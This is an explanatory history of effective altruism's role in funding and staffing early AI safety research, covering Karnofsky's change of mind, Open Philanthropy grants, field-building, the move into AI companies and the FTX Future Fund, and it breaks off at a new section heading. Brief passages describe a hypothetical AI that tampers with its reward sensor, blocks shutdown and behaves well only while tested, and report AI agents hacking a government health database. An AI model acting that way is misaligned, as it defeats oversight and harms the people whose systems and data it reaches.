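# Effective altruism in early AI safety, and the dispute over its influence on policy

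## What effective altruism is and why its role in AI policy is disputed

Effective altruism is a movement that urges people to find and fund the causes where money or work does the most good. Its members paid for and staffed much of the early research on the dangers of advanced AI, and by autumn 2026 people on several sides of American politics were arguing about the results. Gold (2026) reported in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* that Trump administration officials, who want fast AI development, had cast effective altruists as the enemy. Writers on the left accused the movement of giving Silicon Valley's rich a moral excuse. Some people who share its fear of AI thought it had grown too close to AI companies, including Anthropic, whose stock market listing in November enriched many people with ties to the movement. Defenders answered that effective altruists had worked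 on the problem when almost nobody else would.

### The movement and its test for choosing causes

The idea behind effective altruism predates its name. In 1972 the philosopher Peter Singer argued that anyone who passed a child drowning in a shallow pond would jump in, even if it ruined their shoes. On this view, people in rich countries are always in a similar position, because a donation for malaria nets can also save a life. Singer retells the argument in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it* (2026) and says it helped inspire the Oxford students who started the movement.

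Two Oxford philosophers, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, founded Giving What We Can in 2009. Its members pledge at least 10% of their income to the most effective charities, as Nolan and Forlini (2026) explain in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice and is named after the approximate number of hours in a working life, followed in 2011. In October of that year, according to Quillette's *How Effective Altruism Lost Its Way* (2023), MacAskill told the 80,000 Hours team that they needed a word for someone who tries to live a high-impact life: "'Do-gooder' is the current term, and it sucks." Over a dozen people then tried pairing words such as "effective", "efficient" and "rational" with "altruism" and its synonyms. They chose "effective altruism" and used it in the name of the Centre for Effective Altruism, set up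 in 2011–2012 to house both organisations. The Centre still supports the movement, but nobody directs all of it.

Yascha Mounk, a political scientist who interviewed MacAskill, described effective altruism as both trivially true and controversial, which seems right. Hardly anyone objects to charity that works. Even the definition given by Alice Crary, a philosopher and critic of effective altruism, sounds harmless. In *Against 'Effective Altruism'* (2021), she calls it "a programme for rationalising charitable giving". The controversial part is the claim that one can compare malaria, factory farming and human extinction and say which deserves the next dollar.

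To make that comparison, effective altruists ask how large a problem is, how few resources it already gets and how much progress more resources would buy. Introductions such as Metavert's *Effective Altruism* use the terms scale, neglectedness and tractability. All three have a more exact version, and multiplying them gives the quantity that a donor wants to know:

good done per extra dollar = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% more resources) × (% more resources per extra dollar)

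Effective altruists compare causes by their scale, tractability and neglectedness. A gift of $1 million adds 10% to a field that spends $10 million a year, but only 0.1% to a field that spends $1 billion. If the two fields match in scale and tractability, the same gift does a hundred times as much good in the smaller one. This is a large part of why work on AI risk looked like such a good use of money when few people did it. It also means that the case for giving more weakens as a field's funding grows.

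The scale of a problem depends on which people one counts. Longtermism is the view that the effects of our actions on the far future are a key moral priority. Longtermists worry especially about existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential, because such an event would also mean the loss of all the people who might have lived afterwards. In 2022, MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* called longtermism "a growing strain" of the movement.

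A numerical example shows how this affects the ranking of causes. Singer writes that donors who follow charity evaluators such as GiveWell have directed $1.4 billion to charities that should save over 340,000 lives, which works out at about $4,100 a life. At that price, a donor with $10 million could save about 2,400 people, which we can treat as certain for simplicity. The donor could instead fund research that would lower the chance of human extinction this century by one in a million (an invented figure). The expected value of a choice is the sum of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. With 8 billion people alive, a one-in-a-million chance of saving them all is worth 8,000 lives, more than three times as many as the charities would save, although the research would almost certainly save nobody. This counts only people alive today. If humanity's survival would lead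 to another trillion lives, the research is worth about a million lives in expectation, some 400 times what the charities would save.

Many people find this conclusion absurd. The standard objection is that if expected value settles everything, a large enough imagined prize beats any certain good, however small the chance of winning it, which philosophers call fanaticism. Funding would then go to whoever makes the most extravagant claims about the stakes. The calculation also depends on numbers that nobody can check. With a trillion future lives at stake, the research would still match the sure option if it cut the risk by only 2.4 in a billion, and no known method can distinguish that from one in a million, or from zero. The research could even raise the risk, since work meant to make AI safer could speed up AI development.

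A related objection is that far-future effects may be so hard to predict that the expected value of our actions depends mostly on their near-term effects, even if the future matters astronomically. The philosopher Christian Tarsney examines this argument in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*.

Effective altruists reply that ignoring small chances leads to odd results too. A seat belt makes no difference on almost any given trip, but it is still sensible to wear one. Many of them also deny that the chance of an AI catastrophe is tiny. But the objection is about how much a particular grant changes that chance, not how large the chance is. Someone can think that catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening and also that the grant changes this figure by one in a million.

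Surveys give a rough idea of how many members accept such reasoning. *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization* (Pedersen and Moss, 2025) asked respondents whether, in doing good, nothing matters more than how our actions affect the very distant future. Respondents split into two camps, and the average answer was neutral. They were also neutral on average about accepting a higher chance of achieving nothing, though they leaned towards supporting low-probability, high-impact projects. People who agreed with these ideas tended to rate AI risk higher as a cause. So the tiny-probability argument plays a part in the movement's concern with AI, but a member can share the concern without it, because anyone who expects dangerous AI within a decade or two has reason enough to worry about people already alive.

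### AI safety, AI ethics and the rationalists

In this dispute, AI safety means research and policy work that aims to prevent catastrophe from advanced AI, including loss of human control. It includes technical work such as alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue what people actually want, and political work such as campaigns for mandatory safety tests at frontier AI companies. These companies build the most capable general models, and the usual examples are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

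AI ethics is a separate research community from AI safety, concerned mainly with harms AI already causes, such as discrimination, surveillance and labour abuses. AI ethics researchers can often point to the people harmed, while AI safety researchers have to argue from experiments and trends about an event that has not happened. The border between the two communities is blurry and getting blurrier. When OpenAI's agents hacked an Australian government health database in 2026, Singer counted it as support for a decade of warnings that AI would not always do what people want. It was also a security breach at a public service, which people can condemn without any theory about the far future.

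The two camps are most sharply divided over money and attention. In *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, Faine Greenwood (2026) makes the complaint through a parody about drones. A country declines to regulate drones and does not pay aviation experts to study collisions with passenger jets. Instead, it gives nearly all its money to new graduates and hobby bloggers, who think about superintelligent dogs that grow thumbs and fly drones at people until everyone is dead. The parody works only if advanced AI is as unlikely a threat as the dogs, which the two sides dispute.

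Critics often conflate effective altruism with a third group, the rationalist community. This older online circle formed around the blog Overcoming Bias in 2006–07 and later the forum LessWrong. Its members want to reason better, especially under uncertainty, and several were writing about the dangers of AI before effective altruism had a name. The memberships overlap a good deal. In *EA Safety* (2026), Venkatesh Rao, a blogger who has known many rationalists for almost 20 years, now puts them all under one label, the "EA formation". The label is defensible as shorthand for a social scene, but it misleads on questions about money or responsibility, since a person who gives a tenth of their salary to malaria charities may never have read LessWrong, and a LessWrong regular may give nothing away.

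### How many effective altruists there are, and what they believe

Nobody keeps a membership list, so every figure for the movement's size depends on what one counts. The Centre for Effective Altruism counts people who use its own programmes. Li (2026), in *CEA is growing again*, reports that about 58,000 people took at least a first step in 2025, which could be as little as viewing three pages of the movement's website. About 10,000 of them engaged repeatedly, and 4,900 were starting to take substantial action, which mostly meant attending one of the Centre's main conferences. All three figures were about 25% higher than in 2024, after two years of moderate decline. An earlier estimate, *Is effective altruism growing?*, put the movement at about 7,400 active members around 2021, with about $46 billion committed to its causes. That estimate predates the 2022 collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency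 exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been the movement's public face and was later convicted of fraud. The definitions differ too much to show a trend, but by any of them the movement has a few thousand committed people and access to a very large amount of money. Much of the money comes through one grantmaker, Open Philanthropy (Coefficient Giving since November 2025), whose main funders are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook.

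The latest survey of effective altruists with published results, from 2024, had 2,078 respondents. Nolan and Forlini note that they were mostly male (68.8%), white (75%) and left-leaning (70%), with an average age of 32.4. Pedersen and Moss found that 35% of respondents called AI risk a top priority, while 30% said the same of global health and poverty. Respondents who considered themselves highly engaged favoured long-term causes more than the rest did.

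| Share of the movement's resources that respondents would give to | Highly engaged | Less engaged |
|---|---|---|
| Longtermist causes, including global catastrophic risks | 38.9% | 29.7% |
| Near-term causes that help people | 29.6% | 45.8% |

The survey's sample is not random, and less engaged members probably answered less often. Since they care less about AI on average, the survey may overstate how much the wider movement cares about it. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre, says in eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that global health and development has for many years received much more money than AI. Critics who equate the movement with AI safety are therefore wrong about its budget, though they are closer to the truth about its most active members.

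### Three questions that the dispute runs together

Two accusations recur in this dispute, conflict of interest and regulatory capture, and they need different evidence. A conflict of interest exists when a secondary interest, such as money or family ties, could improperly sway a person's professional judgement. It can exist without wrongdoing, so an official who owns shares in a company she regulates has a conflict even if she always rules against the company. Showing a conflict requires evidence of people's interests and relationships. Regulatory capture is the shaping of regulation to serve the regulated industry, or some firms in it, instead of the public. An example is a licensing rule written with the help of the three largest companies and so costly that only they can comply. Showing capture requires examining the rules themselves to see who benefits.

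Much of the argument in 2026 conflated three separate questions. The first is who did the early work on AI risk, which includes the historical question of what would have happened without the movement. Others might have taken up the problem anyway, or the movement's field-building (its grants, fellowships, courses and careers advice) might have been necessary for a research field to form. The second is who influences policy now, through money, jobs and access to officials. The third is whether that influence is improper. Answering it requires a standard as well as facts, ideally the same standard one would apply to a trade union, a church or an oil company. The answers to the three questions are independent. A movement can start a field and later lose control of it, or have great influence on a law and use it openly and well.

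In a memo that circulated in the White House in September 2026, a political adviser to Trump wrote that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*). The phrase shows how easily the questions are confused. "Built" makes a historical claim, and a fairly plausible one. "Pipeline" suggests that concern about AI flows from a single source today, and "doom" suggests that it is baseless. Evidence for the historical claim does not support the other two.

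The main parties to the dispute are answering different questions, which is one reason they don't address each other's arguments. According to Scribner's *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (2026), the administration argues that the movement's view of AI risk would put the United States behind China. Trump himself calls the idea of an AI takeover a hoax. In *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (2026), Justin Wang argues that a network of linked political committees, philanthropies and research groups planned the campaign for a slowdown in advance. On the left, Dylan Gyauch-Lewis argues in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (2026) that the technology elite embraced the movement because it justified hoarding wealth. Jacob Davis objects in Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) that the movement's money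 increasingly goes to other effective altruists. Greenwood and many in AI ethics hold that speculative dangers draw attention away from real ones.

Other critics think the movement does too little to restrain AI companies. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Connor Williams (2026) argues that the movement is too close to these companies and too willing to hand the future to AI. In *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, Émile Torres (2026) calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization". Anthropic's leaders reject that description. The company's president, Daniela Amodei, has said of the movement's name, "I don't identify with that terminology."

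Among the defenders, Singer argues that effective altruists took up AI safety while it was neglected and have turned out to be right. In *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, Abi Olvera (2026) argues that the public is judging a broad movement by its loudest minority, and that many members, even in AI safety, do not believe that AI will kill everyone.

Some of these charges conflict. Wang describes a movement organised to slow the AI industry, while Williams describes one too entangled with that industry to stop it. Both could be partly right, since a movement without a leader can include campaigners for a slowdown as well as employees of the companies they want to slow, but then neither description would fit the whole movement.

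## How effective altruists came to lead early work on AI risk

The people who took up the dangers of advanced AI in the early 2000s had little money. Few of them had trained as AI researchers, and most AI researchers ignored them. By 2022, effective altruist donors were funding much of the research on those dangers outside AI companies, and people from effective altruist circles had led safety teams inside them. The change owed a great deal to Holden Karnofsky, a charity evaluator who at first rejected the cause and later helped give away a very large fortune.

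### Before the movement

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on AI, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. The singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI starts to improve too fast for people to keep up, and at first Yudkowsky wanted to bring it closer. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, date the institute's change of aim to 2005, after its staff realised that a superintelligent machine could drive humanity extinct. The worry predated 2005. Open Philanthropy's 2016 review of the institute's record cited detailed public writing from as early as 2001 on how to give an AI goals that match human values. At the time, very few other people were paying attention to the problem.

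For most of its first decade the institute did little technical research. It published essays, tried to win over intellectuals and co-hosted a conference called the Singularity Summit. Its lead donor was Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal. In 2013 it turned to full-time research and renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI.

The subject gained a place at a university in 2005, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom opened the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Bostrom had already made two arguments that people in the field still use. His short 2003 essay "Astronomical Waste" gave an early version of the longtermist case for putting existential risk before everything else. In another paper that year, he described an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which therefore turns everything it can reach, including people, into paperclips. The AI does this because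 its designers gave it a goal that leaves out almost everything people care about, not because it is malicious.

Yudkowsky meanwhile built an audience, first on Overcoming Bias and then on LessWrong, with a long series of essays on reasoning known as "The Sequences". Most of the essays are not about AI, but they attracted readers who were willing to accept odd conclusions if the argument led there, and the idea of an AI catastrophe seemed very odd in the 2000s. Many of today's prominent safety researchers trace their career choice to these essays or to Yudkowsky's book-length Harry Potter fan fiction, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*.

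Charity evaluation developed separately. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded GiveWell in 2007. That year Karnofsky also met people from the Overcoming Bias circle, who told him about Bostrom's essay and Yudkowsky's institute. He enjoyed the conversations but gave the ideas little weight. In June 2010 he wrote on GiveWell's blog that he did not see the institute as a strong opportunity for donors. The two groups kept mixing anyway. Late that year LessWrong held a contest for the best article on efficient charity, and GiveWell's readers increasingly asked whether they should give to Yudkowsky. Many of the people who would be called effective altruists had already met when MacAskill's colleagues chose the movement's name in 2011.

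### Karnofsky's case against the Singularity Institute

In May 2012 Karnofsky answered those readers at length on LessWrong. In *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012), he declined to recommend the institute and argued that its ideas would make a catastrophe more likely if people accepted them.

He first set out the institute's argument as he understood it. A machine far more intelligent than people would have a utility function, a rule that scores possible outcomes. It would act to get the highest score, and nobody could stop it. The things humans value are a tiny subset of the things a machine could aim for, so its goals would be disastrous unless somebody designed them with great care. Researchers therefore needed a theory of "Friendliness" before anyone built such a machine.

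Karnofsky doubted that a theory could ever justify switching the machine on. Even if 100 of the most intelligent and experienced people in the world had checked the proof that its goals were safe, he would still put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90%. He reasoned that complex plans usually fail unless people can test and correct them, and that no one could correct this one after the first trial.

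His other main objection was that the institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI, which he called a tool. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. Karnofsky wrote that a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given the available data. The tool then explains the result to a user, while the agent carries out the action. If programmers can separate calculating an action from carrying it out, as they could in nearly all the software of the time, they can leave out the second step. A very powerful tool could even help people work out how to build a safe agent, in which case the institute's theorising would have been unnecessary.

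He also thought the organisation was weak, with few achievements and no impressive endorsements from relevant experts. He believed that withholding money would probably serve its mission better than donating. Luke Muehlhauser, then its executive director, had read a draft and broadly accepted the complaints about past competence.

Some donors told Karnofsky that even an infinitesimal chance of success would make the institute the best charity in the world. Critics call this kind of reasoning from tiny probabilities fanaticism. Karnofsky and the institute's leading figures both rejected it, and the leading figures thought the danger was likely enough to matter without it. Karnofsky later found that key staff at MIRI and at Bostrom's institute usually argued for probabilities of at least 1% or 10%.

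### What changed his mind

Karnofsky described his reversal four years later in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*. He had committed himself to the cause by then, but the 2012 post and a statement he made in June 2014 support the order of events he gives.

He was influenced most by the question of why so few AI experts endorsed the institute's arguments. In 2012 he assumed that an important topic would have experts, and that their silence meant they had strong counterarguments they weren't bothering to share. In 2013 GiveWell's staff moved to San Francisco, where he met more people who worked on machine learning. He gathered that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the risks or afraid of looking unserious, and did not necessarily have concrete reasons to dismiss the risks. In January 2014 his team began what it called a shallow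 investigation, a brief look that helps a funder decide what to study further. By June his best guess was that people were neglecting the problem without good reason.

Then Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. The book makes much the same case as MIRI had, but in more careful prose and from an Oxford institute. Karnofsky had skimmed it before publication and would have predicted that AI researchers would ignore or pan it. Instead it drew wide and mostly favourable attention. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher at Berkeley, agreed that aligning machines with human values was a problem. Karnofsky found the published criticisms unconvincing and saw no AI researcher using his argument about tools.

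He had also since learned more about machine learning, which weakened the distinction he had relied on between tools and agents. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to earn a reward, and he thought an agent might be much easier to build than a tool in this setting. Deep learning made it hard to see why a system preferred one action to another, so a tool might not be able to explain its advice.

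In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit co-founded by MIT professor Max Tegmark, held a conference on AI risk in Puerto Rico. Open Philanthropy (Coefficient Giving since November 2025), which had grown out of a GiveWell project, paused its own investigation to see the outcome. An open letter followed the conference, and Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million for research. The letter was broad, and Karnofsky did not read it as an endorsement of Bostrom, but he came away convinced that the experts were not holding back a decisive counterargument.

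That inference was reasonable, because he had made a prediction and it had failed. But the failed prediction is weaker evidence than it might seem, because experts who have never thought hard about a question will not produce a good rebuttal even if one exists. Karnofsky came to believe that successful machine learning researchers had often not had time to think about long-term risks. He concluded that nobody clearly qualified as an expert on the subject, and that nobody had clearly thought about it more than Bostrom or the relevant staff at MIRI. He resolved to give more weight to arguments that were getting attention among effective altruists. A funder who reasons this way will notice neglected problems early, but will find it harder to learn from outsiders that the insiders are wrong.

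Karnofsky considered whether his friends had swayed him. He shared a house with Nick Beckstead, a colleague who had worked at Bostrom's institute. He judged his changing social circle to be a real but relatively minor factor, though outsiders cannot check that judgment.

### The 2016 decision to make AI risk a priority

Open Philanthropy looks for neglected causes, and Musk's gift suggested that AI risk might no longer be one. The events that had persuaded Karnofsky might have persuaded everyone else too. Open Philanthropy helped pay for the grant programme that the Future of Life Institute ran with Musk's money, commissioned a survey of the field, and decided that the cause was still neglected.

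In May 2016, Karnofsky's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* set out the reasons for working on AI risk, using the movement's usual criteria of importance, neglectedness and tractability. He considered the problem important because of what he called transformative AI, which would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He put the chance of it arriving within 20 years at 10% or more. He thought most of the effects would probably be good, but that people might misuse the technology, or a system might pursue a badly specified goal in ways its designers had not foreseen.

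As for neglect, only a few organisations worked on these risks, and most of them had ties to effective altruism. Few of their staff had experience in mainstream AI research. Musk, the largest early donor, came from outside the movement and had moved his time and much of his money to OpenAI, then a new non-profit research company. Karnofsky knew of no other private funder on that scale. The movement came to lead the field partly because of Musk's move.

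His biggest doubt had long been whether the problem was tractable, since research on a technology that might be 20 or 100 years away could easily be futile. He had since come to think that some of the technical problems were concrete enough to start on. He gave the example of an AI that learns to play Atari games by trying to maximise its score. A more capable system acting in the real world might find that it could get the highest reward by tampering with the sensor that reports the reward, and by preventing anyone from switching it off or undoing the change. It might behave well in every test and do this only once it knew enough about the world to succeed. Researchers could look for designs that avoid this before such a system existed.

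The post lists reservations, several of which anticipate later critics. Karnofsky saw a risk that he was in an "echo chamber" of his closest advisers and other effective altruists. To test his views, his team asked to talk with 35 AI researchers it did not know well, seeking out sceptics in particular, and 25 agreed. He found fewer strong sceptics than he had expected, but a few prominent researchers who might have been highly sceptical declined to talk, and most of those who did talk had not spent much time on the question. The conversations are therefore better evidence that AI researchers would tolerate the work than that they thought it was right.

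He also thought at the time that government regulation of AI would probably be unhelpful or even harmful, and he worried that alarming media coverage might bring it on too soon. His plans included money for policy analysis, but he was willing to accept a conclusion that governments should leave AI alone for the foreseeable future.

### Paying for a field

Karnofsky wanted to fund, among other things, "pipeline building", meaning fellowships and similar programmes that would produce more people with a deep knowledge of both AI and its risks. He argued that this could be worthwhile even if the early research proved useless, because the people would still be there later.

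When Open Philanthropy considered its first grant to MIRI in 2016, it reviewed five of MIRI's recent results unusually thoroughly. Four technical advisers, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, took part. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student wrote outside reviews of the papers, and Daniel Dewey, the programme officer for AI, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda. Reviewers generally found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, and the advisers thought the total output was comparable to one to three years' work by an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student. MIRI had predicted that reviewers with so little time would probably not be impressed, whether or not it had made real progress.

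Open Philanthropy decided against giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years and gave it $500,000 instead. Its staff thought their assessment of MIRI's research might be wrong, because so few people were qualified to judge it. They wanted more researchers in the field and more varied approaches, and they wanted to reward MIRI for having described the problem early. They also noted that MIRI's values matched their own, "particularly with respect to effective altruism". MIRI would probably have received nothing under an ordinary scientific review. But a funder trying to start a field has few people to choose from, and it may sensibly pay for research it finds weak. The drawback is that funding decisions then rest partly on shared values instead of results.

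In September 2016, MIRI announced that it had received its largest grant to date, though larger sums followed. The institute hoped to double its research team.

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | MIRI | $500,000 for one year | General support |
| 2016 | Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | $5.5 million | Launch of the centre |
| October 2017 | MIRI | $3.75 million over three years | General support |
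| February 2019 | MIRI | $2.65 million over two years | General support, including summer fellows, workshops and internships |

The Berkeley grant matters most for judging how closed the field was. Russell, who leads the centre, was an established mainstream academic who wrote a standard AI textbook. According to Lifeboat Foundation's *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Open Philanthropy had given about $7.5 million to AI risk by that autumn, so his centre had received nearly three-quarters of the total. Smaller grants to groups closer to effective altruism included $100,000 for the Future of Life Institute and $100,000 over two years for AI Impacts, which studies strategic questions such as when advanced AI might arrive.

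Based on MIRI's accounts, Open Philanthropy's $500,000 would make up an estimated 20% to 24% of the institute's revenue in 2016, when it expected between $1.6 million and $2 million from other sources. The 2017 and 2019 grants overlapped, and they averaged about $2.6 million a year, more than the $1.65 million that MIRI spent on everything in 2015. The Committee for Effective Altruism Support made the 2019 decision, although the money counted as spending on AI risk. By then Open Philanthropy was treating support for the movement and support for the research as overlapping jobs.

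Across the field, the balance between donors shifted within two years. In 2015 Open Philanthropy gave about $1.2 million to technical AI safety, roughly an eighth of Musk's gift. It gave about $6.6 million in 2016 and $43.2 million in 2017, although $30 million of the 2017 figure was a single grant to OpenAI. Its yearly total peaked at $81.7 million in 2021. Any estimate of its share of all safety funding would be hard to defend, because AI companies were also paying safety researchers themselves. But Campos and Schiff have no doubt that Open Philanthropy quickly became the field's main grantmaker, with $330 million in grants by 2023.

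### From student group to research job

Funding alone could not fill the new jobs, because no university offered a degree in preventing AI catastrophe. Funders had no familiar credentials to judge applicants by, and applicants had no obvious place to earn any, so effective altruists and rationalists created substitutes for both.

Around 2020, students usually entered the field through several effective altruist organisations. A computer science undergraduate with doubts about AI might join a campus effective altruism group and read *Superintelligence* with its members. The group would point her to 80,000 Hours, which recommended AI safety as one of the best careers. Its advisers spoke to applicants one to one, and its job board listed openings at non-profits and AI companies. Such advice changes the supply of researchers quite cheaply, because it reaches people who have not yet chosen a career.

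She could then contribute online before anyone had hired her. On LessWrong, a newcomer could post an idea and get detailed criticism within days, where a journal might take months. Transformer reports that the AI Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot, requires new members to first earn the trust of existing ones, for instance by posting good work on LessWrong, and that a professional job in alignment is not enough. Funders and employers read these sites, so a strong series of posts could substitute for a degree. Posting there could also teach newcomers to write for the existing members.

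Fellowships and stipends helped people enter the field. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $150,000 for a project that supported programmers for three to six months while they retrained for safety work. MIRI had earlier helped start the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning, and a summer programme called SPARC. Towards the end of the period, a programme now known as MATS began pairing early-career researchers with experienced mentors. Prizes could also attract people who would never have applied for a job. In 2016, MIRI's director said that, with enough money, he would like to put $5 million into prizes for open technical problems.

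Many people from these programmes ended up working in the same few buildings. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, also ran a shared office in Berkeley for people in AI safety and effective altruism. A shared office saves money and lets researchers test ideas on each other over lunch. Funders, grantees and company employees who share one also become friends, housemates and partners. Lightcone closed the office in 2023, partly because its staff feared that the community it supported had helped speed up AI development.

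### Two scholarly accounts of the field

Rao watched the rationalists grow from one personal blog into a "powerhouse institutional landscape". Academics have since tried to explain how these institutions are related.

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton began their study in 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried was giving large sums to the movement, and published it in 2024 as *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*. An epistemic culture is the set of habits by which a group decides what counts as knowledge. The researchers examined four places where such habits form: career advice and web forums, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They concluded that communities interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk had merged into one "AI safety epistemic community". In their account, recruitment and research reinforce each other. Forums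 and careers advice bring in newcomers who share certain assumptions, the newcomers write forecasts and papers that build on those assumptions, and the papers help to recruit more people. Members also take these ideas into jobs at companies, universities and policy organisations.

Ahmed said in an interview for Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that some computer science professors took money from Bankman-Fried's foundation to buy themselves out of a semester's teaching. They regarded it as a grant like any other and did not ask what project lay behind it. Ahmed also said that colleagues had seen forum posts in which people proposed not mentioning a project's connection to effective altruism. If people did this, newcomers could not always tell whose priorities they were serving. Ahmed gave no count of such posts, so it is hard to know how common the practice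 was.

The study describes only one community, though in depth, so it cannot show whether AI safety was more closed than other small research fields. Most disciplines recruit through friends and teach their students which questions matter. The study itself was published in a similar setting, a special issue whose editors came from the social-science side of AI research, close to AI ethics. One of the editors, Jenna Burrell, told Hendrix that the contributors had reviewed one another's papers. People can also reach a correct conclusion in a reading group, so the way a belief spreads does not settle whether it is true.

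Separate evidence suggests that the isolation had drawbacks. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked safety researchers outside academia why they did not publish in ordinary machine learning venues. One common answer, according to Transformer, was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." Researchers in natural language processing complained that newcomers to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, kept rediscovering existing methods. Transformer receives most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, so this criticism does not come from a hostile outsider.

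Campos and Schiff treat the same people as an elite-led philanthropic movement without the mass membership of, say, environmentalism. Campos is an insider who founded SaferAI, an AI safety organisation. Their chapter is an interpretive history, and it is most useful on the split that opened around 2015. The older group around MIRI thought that AI would at some point improve very suddenly and that making it safe was extremely hard. The newcomers, whose central figures were Karnofsky, Christiano and Amodei, expected more gradual progress and thought the technical problems were easier to solve. Someone who holds the first view will want the theory finished before a dangerous machine exists. On the second view, it makes sense to experiment on existing systems and learn as they improve, and the best systems were in companies.

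The chapter also explains why the disagreement lasted. Environmentalists can track their progress by measuring wildlife or carbon dioxide. Funders of AI safety were trying to prevent an event that had never happened, so they relied on indirect signs of progress, and those signs depended on the theories in dispute. Effective altruists make the problem harder by also asking what would have happened without a grant. If Alice gets a grant while ten other teams are pursuing the same idea, her discoveries may add little, since somebody else would have made them anyway. The question is the right one to ask, but its answer often can't be checked, so two honest funders can disagree about whether the same grant did any good.

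### Into the AI companies

The links with AI companies are older than the movement. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of DeepMind's founders, met Peter Thiel through Yudkowsky, and Thiel became the company's first investor. DeepMind started in 2010 with the stated aim of building artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do any mental task as well as a person. Émile Torres tells Hendrix that all the leading AI companies emerged from a bundle of ideologies that includes rationalism and effective altruism, and that without it we would almost certainly not be talking about artificial general intelligence now. The introduction to Thiel is good evidence of a connection, but much weaker evidence for the rest of the claim, because the founders might have found another investor.

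OpenAI followed in 2015 with backing from Musk, Thiel, Sam Altman and others. Amodei and Christiano both attended its founding dinner, and each later led its safety team. In between, they advised Open Philanthropy on the MIRI grant. All four advisers on that grant also helped write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which restated the worry as engineering problems, such as how to stop a cleaning robot from knocking over a vase to save time. The paper helped bring the subject into mainstream research because machine learning students could work on such problems without accepting any claims about superintelligence.

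These senior people were capable researchers who already belonged to the small circle that the funder consulted. The fellowships mostly supplied the junior staff who came after them. Both groups had similar reasons to choose companies, which had the computers and the most advanced models and paid far better than universities. In those years, DeepMind and OpenAI also allowed research with no commercial purpose. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, told Transformer that he had been "relatively well-insulated" from the business side.

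The funder, Open Philanthropy, encouraged the move. It wrote in 2016 that safety research seemed most promising when closely tied to work at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, and its staff guessed that safety researchers would do the most good at top AI labs. They admitted that this was largely intuition and that they didn't yet know what the labs would produce. The argument's obvious weakness, which people in the field have debated ever since, is that a safety researcher who makes a model more reliable also makes it easier to sell, and a company that sells more can build the next model sooner.

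In 2021 Amodei, Olah and other former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, which Amodei ran. Christiano also left OpenAI and set up the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studied theory and later started a project to test companies' models for dangerous abilities. All three were among the four advisers who had reviewed MIRI's papers, and they took on these roles within about five years of that review.

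### The FTX Future Fund

Until 2022, a researcher whom Open Philanthropy turned down had few other places to ask for a large grant. In February 2022, Bankman-Fried's foundation opened the FTX Future Fund to support longtermist projects. Beckstead, who had led Open Philanthropy's investigation of MIRI, ran the fund, and MacAskill advised it. The field therefore had a second source of money, but the people judging applications were not very different from those at Open Philanthropy.

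By August the fund had already made $18.7 million in identifiable grants to AI safety, and the full amount may have been about $32 million. One of the larger grants, of $6.6 million, went to Redwood Research, a Berkeley non-profit that had received $9.4 million from Open Philanthropy the year before. In September the fund offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for essays that would substantially change its staff's views on when advanced AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. This was unusual for a grantmaker and partly answered the worry about echo chambers, although the fund would choose many of the winners by whether they had persuaded its own staff.

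FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, after customers had rushed to withdraw deposits that the exchange no longer held. The Future Fund's leaders had resigned the day before, saying they would probably be unable to honour many of their grants. Some recipients had already hired people or left jobs because they had been promised funding. Others had received the money but might have to return it if it belonged to the exchange's customers. Open Philanthropy invited affected grantees to apply to it instead, and the field again depended mainly on one funder.

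## How the movement's money and people reached governments

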